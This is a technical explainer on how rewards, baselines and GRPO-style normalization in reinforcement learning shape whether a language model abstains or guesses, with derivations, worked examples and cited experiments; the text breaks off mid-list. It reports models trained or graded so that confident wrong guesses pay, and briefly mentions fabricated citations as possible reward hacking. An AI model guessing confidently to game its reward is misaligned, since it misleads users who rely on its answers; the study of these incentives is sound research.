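# How reward baselines and normalization change a model's incentive to say it does not know

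## What a model is paid for answering, guessing and abstaining

A large language model is a program that generates text one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. During post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, some procedure gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

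Users ask a model many questions whose answers it does not know. The model can then abstain, which means declining to answer for that reason, or it can attempt an answer. An attempt that is unlikely to be right is a guess. Wrong guesses stated confidently are a large part of what researchers call hallucination.

Reinforcement learning can push a model toward guessing or toward abstaining. The most obvious influence is how much reward the designer gives for a right answer, a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know". How the training software processes those rewards also matters, but gets less attention. The software subtracts a reference value from each reward, often divides the result by a measure of spread, and penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. These steps can strengthen or weaken the incentive to abstain, and in some conditions they replace the designer's penalty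 for wrong answers with a different one.

### From a reward to a change in the model

The algorithms in question are mostly policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the field's word for the model under training). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, reduces the family to a single expression. For a whole response it reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

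Here x is the question, y is the model's response, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ generates that response. The term ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response more probable. A is the advantage, a measure of how good the response was. The update moves the parameters in that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative, and it moves them further when A is larger in magnitude.

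In each round of training, the software samples several responses to a question from the current model, scores them, turns the scores into advantages, and uses those to adjust the parameters slightly. It then repeats the process with new questions and the updated model, often for thousands of rounds. Suppose the question asks for the year of an obscure treaty, and the model's four responses are 1871, 1874, 1871 and "I don't know". Each response gets an advantage and affects the parameters in proportion to it. A response that the model did not generate has no direct effect, however good it would have been, so the algorithm cannot reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it in training.

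Current practice uses two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then optimize the first model using the reward model's output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by running the model's code or comparing its final answer with a reference answer, so no model of human preferences is needed. RLVR is newer, and developers use it most in domains such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

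An RLVR designer has to set the reward for "I don't know", even if only by letting the checker mark it as wrong. In RLHF, that reward comes from the human raters' preferences instead.

The reward passes through up to three further steps on its way to the update:

- The software subtracts a baseline, a reference value such as the average reward of the responses sampled for the same question. In principle this reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update.
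- Many algorithms then scale the result, usually by dividing it by the standard deviation of those same rewards. What comes out is the advantage.
- A KL penalty, whose strength is written β, charges the model for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Some implementations subtract this charge from the reward at the start, others add it to the objective separately.

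### The answering threshold

Leave those steps aside for a moment and consider only the reward. A response can be correct, wrong or an abstention. Let the three payoffs be c, w and a, with c greater than w, and let q be the probability that the model's answer to a given question is correct if it attempts one. An attempt then earns c with probability q and w with probability 1 − q, so its expected reward is qc + (1 − q)w. An abstention earns a for certain. Answering pays more when

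qc + (1 − q)w > a

Collecting the terms in q gives q(c − w) > a − w, and dividing by c − w, which is positive, gives the answering threshold t:

answer when q > t, where t = (a − w) / (c − w)

The numerator is how much more reward the model gets for abstaining than for a wrong answer, and the denominator is how much more it gets for a correct answer than for a wrong one. As long as a is between w and c, the threshold is between 0 and 1.

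| Correct (c) | Abstain (a) | Wrong (w) | Calculation | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 / 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 / 5.5 | about 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 |

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. With the rewards in the first row, answering gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and abstaining gives 0, so answering is better. In the third row, answering averages 0.7 and abstaining gives 0.8, so abstaining is slightly better. In the fourth row, answering averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65, so abstaining is much better.

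The first four rows are ternary rewards, which give each outcome a separate value. The last row is a binary reward, which separates correct responses from everything else, and its threshold is zero. A common ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the wrong-answer penalty. The general formula then simplifies to t = λ/(1 + λ), so a threshold of t requires a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t).

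The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) studies pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts inputs into classes can also reject an input without classifying it. For example, a sorter of handwritten characters might pass a smudged one to a clerk. The best policy is to reject an input when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cutoff set by the relative penalties for errors and rejections. Recent work on language models still calls λ/(1 + λ) Chow's threshold.

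Two of the rows in the table share a threshold of 0.5 although one punishes errors and the other rewards abstention. This is no coincidence. Add a constant k to all three payoffs and multiply them all by a positive number m, and the threshold becomes

((ma + k) − (mw + k)) / ((mc + k) − (mw + k)) = m(a − w) / m(c − w) = t

Both k and m cancel. The third row shows how to use this. Subtract 0.8 from each of its payoffs and (1, 0.8, 0) turns into (0.2, 0, −0.8). Multiply by 5 and it is (1, 0, −4). Paying 0.8 for an abstention is therefore the same bargain as fining a wrong answer 4 points. (A negative m would reverse the rule, since it would make errors the best outcome.)

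What multiplication does change is the strength of the incentive. The amount by which answering beats abstaining is

(c − w)(q − t)

For a question with q = 0.6, the payoffs (1, 0.8, 0) make an attempt worse than an abstention by 0.2, and the payoffs (1, 0, −4) make it worse by 1.0. The size of this gap doesn't matter to an agent that simply picks the better option, but it matters in training, because a fivefold larger gap can push the parameters five times as hard while the KL penalty does not grow with it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) multiplies all the payoffs by a factor that shrinks as the threshold rises, so that the large penalties at high thresholds do not dominate training, and proves that this scaling leaves the rule for answering unchanged.

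Subtracting a baseline adds the same constant to all three rewards, and dividing by a standard deviation multiplies them by a positive number. If the baseline and standard deviation were fixed in advance, neither step could move the threshold. But the software usually computes both from the responses the model has just sampled, so they depend on how often it answered, abstained and was right. The cancellation above assumes that k and m are the same for every sample of responses, and under group normalization they can vary from one sample to the next.

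### Why binary grading favours the guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, makes the best-known argument about these incentives. It shows that pretraining would produce some false statements even from error-free text. It also argues that false statements survive post-training, which is partly meant to remove them, because the field grades models like exams that deduct no marks for wrong answers.

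Call a grader binary if it gives every response either 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. Suppose the model knows that the grader is binary but is unsure which responses will earn a 1. Some non-abstaining response must earn a 1, and the list of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero of earning it. That response has a positive expected score, while an abstention has an expected score of zero. Abstaining is therefore never optimal, whatever the model believes. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the threshold is zero.

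OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. The proof that guessing scores higher assumes that every question has an answer the grader would accept. If a question has no right answer, a guess and an abstention both score zero, so the model still has no incentive to say it does not know.

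Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, and nine used binary grading with no credit for abstaining. These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit for abstaining, but its instructions seem to rank an unhelpful "I don't know" below a fair response with factual errors.

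*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, adds measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, even a very small penalty for wrong answers, anything above roughly 0.08 points, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

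Then the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5%, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its errors rose to 76.7%. It made new attempts on about 62% of the questions, which added about 6 points of accuracy and about 56 points of errors. Fewer than one in ten of the extra attempts were correct, but they still raised its score under binary grading.

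The same paper tests how grading affects the adoption of a method for reducing errors. Four leading models of the time generated two independent answers to each question and abstained if the two disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method. When the same responses are graded with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

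Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, since a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (For t = 0.75, the 2025 text gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the later version.) Exams have long done this, and the paper's examples include India's JEE and NEET entrance tests and earlier forms of the American SAT. They also consider this fairer, because when the penalty is unstated, a cautious model and a bold one can each be right about what the examiner wanted.

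Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not ensure that it abstains often enough. The four models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose through 0, 1, 3 and 9. Yet at 3 and 9, without the two-answer check, every one of them scored below zero, worse than if it had abstained on every question. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found an even weaker response. It compared scores of +3 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one with scores of +1 and −4. If abstaining scores 0, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 0.25 to 0.8, so coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, should drop sharply unless the model is nearly always sure. Coverage barely changed, and many models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. A sentence in the prompt did not override whatever these models had learned about when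 to answer, so they have to learn to act on the penalty in training.

The argument about binary grading is about tests. Kalai and colleagues hold that test scores influence development indirectly, through the choice of data, architectures and algorithms. They do not run a training experiment to show this, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis names two causes of hallucination, a missing fact and a reward for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. In RLVR the link is much more direct. When the checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, that binary grade is the training reward, and every update uses it.

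### The ideal test-taker and the trained model

The threshold describes how an agent would choose if it knew its q for every question and picked the option with the larger of two expected payoffs. Policy-gradient training only makes some sampled responses slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, without explicitly computing q or comparing the payoffs.

In the simplest case the two agree. Let the model attempt a question with probability p, and let one adjustable number, used for that question alone, control p through the usual logistic curve. The average push of the reward on that number is then

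p(1 − p)(c − w)(q − t)

The first three factors are positive, so the push has the same sign as q − t. It favors answering when q is above the threshold t and abstaining when q is below it. The factor p(1 − p) affects only the speed, but the effect can be large, since the factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half the time and about 0.01 when it attempts 99% of the time. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model of this kind, with a separate number for each question, ends up following Chow's rule under plain policy-gradient training, except in a band around the threshold that narrows as the KL penalty weakens.

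Real models share parameters across questions, so a push toward abstaining on hard questions can spill over onto easy ones. Che and colleagues also prove that when questions share a limited internal signal of confidence, and answering everything would lose points on average, the same penalty can push a model toward abstaining on nearly every question, including ones it can answer. He and colleagues found a different failure when they retrained a model by an earlier method, which states the target threshold in the prompt and sets the penalty to match. The model abstained at almost the same rate for targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. When they changed the scaling of the rewards and advantages, which left every implied threshold the same, the model began to abstain more at higher targets.

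The rewards alone do not determine what a model learns to do when it is unsure. That also depends on whether training by gradient steps brings the model to the threshold that its reward implies.

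## Subtracting the average reward

Training on raw rewards often reinforces bad responses along with good ones. If a reward model scores three responses to a question 7, 8 and 9, an update that uses these positive scores directly makes all three more likely, and the model improves only if the best one's probability rises faster. Subtracting the average, 8, gives −1, 0 and +1, so the update makes the worst response less likely and the best more likely. The subtracted value is called the baseline, and training algorithms differ in how they obtain it.

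### Where the baseline comes from

PPO (proximal policy optimization), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, gets its baseline from a second network. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes advantage estimates that use a learned value function, which predicts the reward to expect from the current state. For a language model, the state is the question plus the tokens (words or word fragments) generated so far, so the baseline changes as the model writes its response. When a model answers "I don't know", an accurate value network starts by predicting the average reward for that question. After "I don't", it predicts something close to the reward for abstaining, because the response will probably be an abstention. If PPO simply subtracts each prediction from the final reward, nearly all the advantage goes to the opening tokens and almost none to "know".

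PPO can also blend in the network's later predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias when those predictions are wrong. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of blending in RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the model reached lower reward with more blending.

The value network is also expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, points out that it is typically about as large as the model under training. It is hard to train as well, since the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the network must make a prediction at every token. Three cheaper baselines use averages of the rewards themselves:

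- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples a group of G responses to the question and subtracts from each reward the mean of the other G − 1.
- GRPO subtracts the mean of all G rewards, the response's own included. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; groups of 4 to 16 are common in later experiments.
- A batch-wide mean averages over the responses to every question in the training batch. It needs only one response per question, but it takes no account of some questions being harder than others.

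Standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. Everything below concerns mean-only advantages, which skip that division.

### Why the choice cancels on average

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward subtracts b · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) from the update. To find the average effect, weight this term by the probability of each response y and add up:

Σ πθ(y | x) · b · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) = b · Σ ∇θ πθ(y | x) = b · ∇θ Σ πθ(y | x) = b · ∇θ 1 = 0

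The first step holds because π∇log π equals ∇π. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the same proof token by token, which also covers PPO's changing baseline.

The proof requires b to be independent of the response whose reward it is subtracted from. The baseline may depend on the question, on other responses, or on tokens already generated. A baseline that meets this condition can be badly wrong without changing the average update, so it cannot by itself move the answering threshold. For example, a value network that always predicts too high a reward makes training noisier, but on average it does not favor guesses or abstentions.

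GRPO's group mean fails the independence condition, because each response's own reward is in it. Fortunately the damage is only a change of scale. Let Ri be the reward of one response and bi the mean of the other rewards in its group. The group's total is Ri + (G − 1)bi, and so

Ri − group mean = (G − 1)/G · (Ri − bi)

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant. With eight responses the constant is 7/8, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate. The same algebra applies to a batch-wide mean over N responses, where the constant is (N − 1)/N.

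Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training a 4-billion-parameter model to state the probability that disrupting a given gene would have a strong effect on cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the observed result. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.038 with PPO, 0.040 with RLOO and 0.036 with mean-only GRPO. All three methods reused each batch of responses for several updates and clipped the larger changes. The proof does not account for this, but the clipping caused no visible bias.

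### The push on abstaining

To see how the average update changes a model's tendency to abstain on one question, let a now be the abstention rate, the probability that the model abstains on that question. Let r₀ be the reward for abstaining (which a stood for earlier), and let μ be the expected reward of an attempt, qc + (1 − q)w. As before, one adjustable number z sets the abstention rate through the logistic curve. A small increase in z raises the log-probability of abstaining at rate 1 − a and lowers the log-probability of attempting at rate a.

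The model abstains with probability a and attempts with probability 1 − a, so the average push on z from one response is

a · (1 − a)(r₀ − b) − (1 − a) · a(μ − b) = a(1 − a)(r₀ − μ)

The baseline cancels, leaving the abstention reward minus the expected reward of answering, all multiplied by a(1 − a). This is the earlier expression p(1 − p)(c − w)(q − t) with its sign reversed, because it now measures the push toward abstaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) proves that for a whole group with its mean reward subtracted, the expression is (G − 1) · a(1 − a)(r₀ − μ).

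With a binary reward, r₀ is 0 and μ is q, so the push is −a(1 − a)q. Training therefore lowers the abstention rate on any question the model sometimes gets right, and does not change it on a question the model always gets wrong. With rewards of +1, 0 and −λ, the push is a(1 − a)(λ − (1 + λ)q), which is positive when q is below λ/(1 + λ).

The factor a(1 − a) also means that training cannot reinforce an abstention the model never samples, because the push is zero when a is zero, however large the reward. Even at an abstention rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain an abstention. Before the reward can have much effect, something else has to make the model abstain occasionally, such as an instruction in the prompt or earlier fine-tuning. The factor is also zero when the model always abstains on a question, and training then provides no evidence that the model could have answered.

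Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction on grade-school math problems, using mean-only advantages and groups of eight. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, and the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. Before training, the model (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct) was right on 70.1% of the problems it attempted, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They ran one or two training runs at each of several penalties. At a quarter or four-fifths of the break-even penalty, the trained models abstained on only 1% to 3% of held-out problems. At four times the break-even penalty, they abstained on at least 99%. A run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy on attempts rose during training above 75%, the level at which answering breaks even under that penalty.

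The formula predicts the right direction for an average problem, but not for some individual ones. At the highest penalty, the models abstained even on problems that the original model had solved in all eight of its samples, although the push on such a problem, taken alone, is toward answering. This is probably due to the spillover from harder questions described earlier.

### A group of eight, worked through

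Suppose a model responds to one question eight times, with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. With a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the group's mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. With a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the mean is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5.

| Response | How many | Reward (0/1) | Advantage | Reward (+1/0/−1) | Advantage |
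|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Abstention | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |

Under the binary reward, an honest abstention and a confident error get the same small negative advantage. Under the ternary reward, an abstention gets a reward of zero but an advantage of +0.5, because the average reward is −0.5.

Subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward makes the group's advantages add up to zero, so the total push on z equals the sum of the abstentions' advantages. That sum is −0.25 under the binary reward and +1 under the ternary reward.

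Suppose instead that the baseline is the batch-wide mean, and that this mean is +0.2 because the other questions in the batch are easier. The ternary advantages become +0.8 for the correct answer, −1.2 for each wrong one and −0.2 for each abstention. The update still favors abstaining, despite the negative advantage, because it pushes the wrong answers down far more and some of the probability they lose shifts to abstention. If the model's true abstention rate is 0.25, the abstentions contribute 2 × (−0.2) × 0.75 = −0.3 to the push on z, and the attempts contribute (0.8 − 6.0) × (−0.25) = +1.3. The total is +1, the same as before. The totals match exactly because the sampled share of abstentions, two in eight, equals the true rate. In other groups the totals differ, but the differences average out to zero. An advantage's sign is therefore an unreliable guide to what happens to abstention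 unless the group's advantages sum to zero.

With the group's own mean, the abstentions' advantage depends on how the attempts went:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstentions | Abstention's advantage (0/1) | Abstention's advantage (+1/0/−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

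In general, with k correct and m wrong responses, an abstention's advantage is (λm − k)/G. It is negative when the accuracy of the group's few attempts, k/(k + m), is above the answering threshold, λ/(1 + λ). Adding abstentions to the group moves the advantage closer to zero but does not change its sign. A binary reward corresponds to λ = 0, so a single correct answer makes every abstention's advantage negative.

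### Small groups

When a group contains few attempts, its update can discourage abstaining even though the model should abstain. For example, the model should abstain if q is 0.3 and λ is 1. In a group with six attempts and two abstentions, the correct attempts still outnumber the wrong ones about 7% of the time. With three attempts and one abstention, this happens about 22% of the time. When it does, the abstentions get a negative advantage. The updates are still right on average over many groups, but individual updates are noisier when the groups are smaller.

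*MC-GRPO* (2026) documents these sign changes. In one example, the advantage of a response with a reward of 0.5 changes sign when the group shrinks from eight responses to four. Deliberately flipping signs during training lowered final accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and more flips lowered it further. The paper instead subtracts the group's median, which a few extreme rewards barely affect. This could shift the threshold for abstaining, because a median that includes the response's own reward lacks the exact cancellation that the mean has.

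*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) calculates that with groups of two to eight, the group mean is likely to be too high on questions with a success rate below 25% and too low on those above 75%. This is compatible with the cancellation because the result applies only to a restricted set of groups, while the average update depends on the average over all groups. On a question with a 10% success rate, for example, any group of four with at least one success has a mean of at least 0.25. Groups with no success have a mean of 0, and including them brings the average back to 0.10.

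When every reward in a group is the same, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. With a binary reward, this happens with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G, where s is the probability that a response is correct and G is the group size. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also reports a large fraction of such groups at that size. The DAPO method discards them and fills the batch with groups from other questions. With mean-only advantages, this makes the average update larger without changing its direction, because it replaces groups that contributed zero with groups that have nonzero advantages.

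A ternary reward leaves fewer uniform groups on hard questions because it scores abstentions and errors differently. If the model abstains a quarter of the time and gets 10% of its attempts right, about 54% of groups of eight provide no training signal under a binary reward, compared with about 4% under a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

Larger groups reduce both problems but require more responses, and they don't always perform better. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) found that groups of 8 generally outperformed groups of 16 to 128. However, those experiments used classical control tasks, where differences in reward within a group may come as much from the situations encountered as from the choices made.

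### Dropping the group mean

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, propose instead to stop subtracting the group mean. Their sign advantage is A = 2r − 1, where r is the binary reward, so every correct response gets +1 and every other response gets −1, whatever else is in the group. A group of four wrong answers would contribute nothing if the mean were subtracted. With the sign advantage, training lowers the probability of all four, which leaves more for answers the model did not sample.

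In 200-step runs training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four, the sign advantage reached 73.8% accuracy and group-mean centering reached 28.4%, averaged over seven runs each. In one logged run of the centered method, 69% of groups provided no training signal. With groups of eight, the accuracies were closer, at 85.8% for the sign advantage and 81.7% for centering.

The evidence for the sign advantage is weaker than the headline gap suggests:

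- Their comparison method, which they call DrGRPO, also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the mean.
- On harder problems from MATH-500, with groups of eight, the sign advantage did slightly worse, at 29.3% against 32.3%.
- The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% in a separate one that used random sampling, a limit of 512 tokens and 200 of the questions. The difference between those two scores is larger than the 45-point gain from the method, so much of the gain may come from learning to finish answers in the expected length or format.

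The sign advantage subtracts a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubles the result. By the cancellation above, its average update for a question points in the same direction as that of a mean-only group, but with groups of four it is about 2.7 times as large (2 divided by 3/4). Any benefit over mean-only centering therefore has to come from the larger steps or from different noise. In a smaller experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several ways of normalizing and centering rewards and found that the choice made little difference over 80 steps.

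The choice of baseline can still change which option a learner settles on. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied a learner choosing among three options that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. When the baseline was low, most sampled options got a positive advantage, so whatever the learner tried became more likely, and some runs settled permanently on the 0.7 option. When the baseline was high, sampled options often became less likely, so the learner kept exploring and every run found the best option. The average update and the amount of noise were the same in both cases. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that preventing early commitment may matter more than reducing noise. The proofs that training can get stuck apply to natural policy gradient, which rescales each update and takes very large steps for rarely chosen options,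 but Chung and colleagues saw similar tendencies in experiments with ordinary policy gradients.

Without a baseline, two reward schemes that set the same threshold for answering can train a model differently. Rewards of (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0, −4) for correct, abstaining and wrong both favor answering only when the probability of being correct exceeds 0.8. The first scheme makes every sampled abstention more likely, which can lead the model to settle on abstaining early in training. The second gives abstentions an advantage of zero, so the model learns only from its attempted answers. Subtracting the mean reward makes the two schemes equivalent except for scale.

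Nie and colleagues did not include abstention in their experiments, so the effect of the sign advantage on it is derived here from the formulas above. If an abstention is worth 0, its advantage is 2 × 0 − 1 = −1, the same as for a wrong answer. The average push on abstaining is −2a(1 − a)q, so the sign advantage favors guessing just as a binary reward with a group mean does. The two methods differ in groups without a correct answer. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, the group mean gives all eight responses an advantage of zero, while the sign advantage gives all eight −1. On a question the model cannot answer, the pushes from the sign advantage cancel on average, but in any particular run they would make the abstention rate drift at random, whereas the group mean would not change it.

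Applying 2r − 1 to the ternary rewards +1, 0 and −1 gives advantages of +1, −1 and −3. Every abstention still gets −1. Yet in the group of eight worked through above, with a true abstention rate of 0.25, the total push on z is +2, twice what the group mean gives, because wrong answers get a much larger penalty. The change of baseline leaves the designer's threshold the same, as the proof requires, but the model reaches it through noisier updates.

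## Dividing by the spread of rewards or by length

With mean-only advantages, the designer's λ sets the answering threshold at λ/(1 + λ). Rewards vary widely within some groups and barely at all within others, so standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to put questions on a common scale. But the standard deviation depends on λ, and in many groups the division cancels λ.

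### How the penalty cancels

Suppose the rewards in a group take only two values, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a fraction ρ of the responses gets H. The group's mean is ρH + (1 − ρ)L, so the mean-only advantages are

H − mean = (1 − ρ)(H − L)

L − mean = −ρ(H − L)

Averaging the squares of these over the group gives a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)(H − L)², and the standard deviation is (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)). Dividing by it removes H − L from both advantages:

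A(H) = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)

A(L) = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) gives these formulas for binary rewards, and He and colleagues derive them for rewards that include abstention. The advantages depend on how many responses got each reward, but not on the rewards' values.

In a group of eight responses with one attempt and seven abstentions, each abstention earns 0. If the attempt is correct, it earns 1 and ρ is 1/8. If it is wrong, it earns −λ and ρ is 7/8.

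| The one attempt | λ | Its mean-only advantage | Its advantage after division | Each abstention's advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | any | +0.875 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | 1 | −0.875 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Wrong | 100 | −87.5 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

When λ is 4.5 and q is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.82, so the model should abstain. The expected reward of an attempt is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65. After division, though, the average advantage of a lone attempt is 0.7 × 2.65 − 0.3 × 2.65, or about +1.06, so training makes the model more likely to answer even though answering loses points on average.

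This happens because a group with a single attempt never contains both a right answer and a wrong one, so the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong are compared across groups. In ten such groups, about seven have a correct attempt and three a wrong one. With mean-only advantages, the total is 7 × 0.875 − 3 × 3.94, or about −5.7, so the errors outweigh the successes. But the standard deviation is 0.33 in the groups with a correct attempt and 1.49 in the groups with a wrong one, exactly 4.5 times as large. Dividing by it cancels the extra weight the designer gave to errors, so the seven successes outweigh the three errors.

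The distortion runs the other way when the penalty is mild. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, and a model with q = 0.4 should answer, for an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = +0.25. A lone attempt nevertheless gets an average advantage of −0.2 × 2.65, or about −0.53. There is also a jump at zero. When λ is exactly 0, a lone wrong attempt gets the same reward as the abstentions, so every advantage in the group is zero. Raising λ to 0.01 takes the attempt's advantage to −2.65, and raising it further to 100 changes nothing. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which smooths the jump only when λ is about as small as that constant.)

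Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the advantages for this version when rewards take only two values. The reward values still cancel, but if one response in eight gets the higher reward, its advantage is 2.47 rather than 2.65.

### Groups with all three outcomes

If a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, λ survives the division, though in a weakened form. Consider four correct answers, three wrong ones and one abstention:

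| λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −1.21 | −0.13 |
| 4.5 | +0.85 | −1.28 | +0.46 |
| 100 | +0.78 | −1.29 | +0.76 |

The abstention's advantage has the right sign, negative when the group's correct answers outweigh its errors and positive once λ exceeds 4/3. But the division limits the size of the advantages. A wrong answer's advantage barely changes as the penalty grows a hundredfold, and at λ = 100 a correct answer and an abstention get almost the same advantage, because both rewards are so far above the reward for an error.

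The effect of λ therefore depends on how often a group contains all three outcomes. With q = 0.7, about 51% of groups of eight contain all three if the model attempts the question 90% of the time, and about 9% do if it attempts the question 10% of the time. A group of two can't contain all three. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. A pair with one attempt and one abstention gives the attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so training favors answering whenever q is above 1/2, whatever the values of λ and the attempt rate.

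### Where the threshold ends up

For larger groups, the average update combines groups whose updates depend on λ with groups whose updates do not. Advantages still add up to zero after the division, so the push toward answering is the sum of the attempts' advantages. The table below gives the average push over all possible groups of eight, calculated from the formulas for q = 0.7 and λ = 4.5.

| How often the model attempts the question | Push toward answering, mean-only | Push toward answering, after division |
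|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.22 | +0.33 |
| 25% | −0.85 | +0.57 |
| 50% | −1.14 | +0.20 |
| 90% | −0.41 | −0.02 |

The reward favors never answering this question, so the mean-only push is correctly negative at every attempt rate. After division, the push is positive until the attempt rate reaches about 72%, and only slightly negative beyond that. If nothing else changed, a model trained on this question would settle at answering it about 72% of the time.

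Che and colleagues work out the general pattern, which depends on how the attempt rate p compares with 1/G:

- When p is well above 1/G but still small, the average push has the sign of the expected reward of answering, so the threshold stays where the designer put it. The size of the push levels off, however. For q = 0.3, groups of 256 and p = 0.05, their measure of it (the push divided by √p) goes only from −0.38 at λ = 1 to −0.79 at λ = 50. Without the division, the corresponding measure goes from −0.40 to −34.7.
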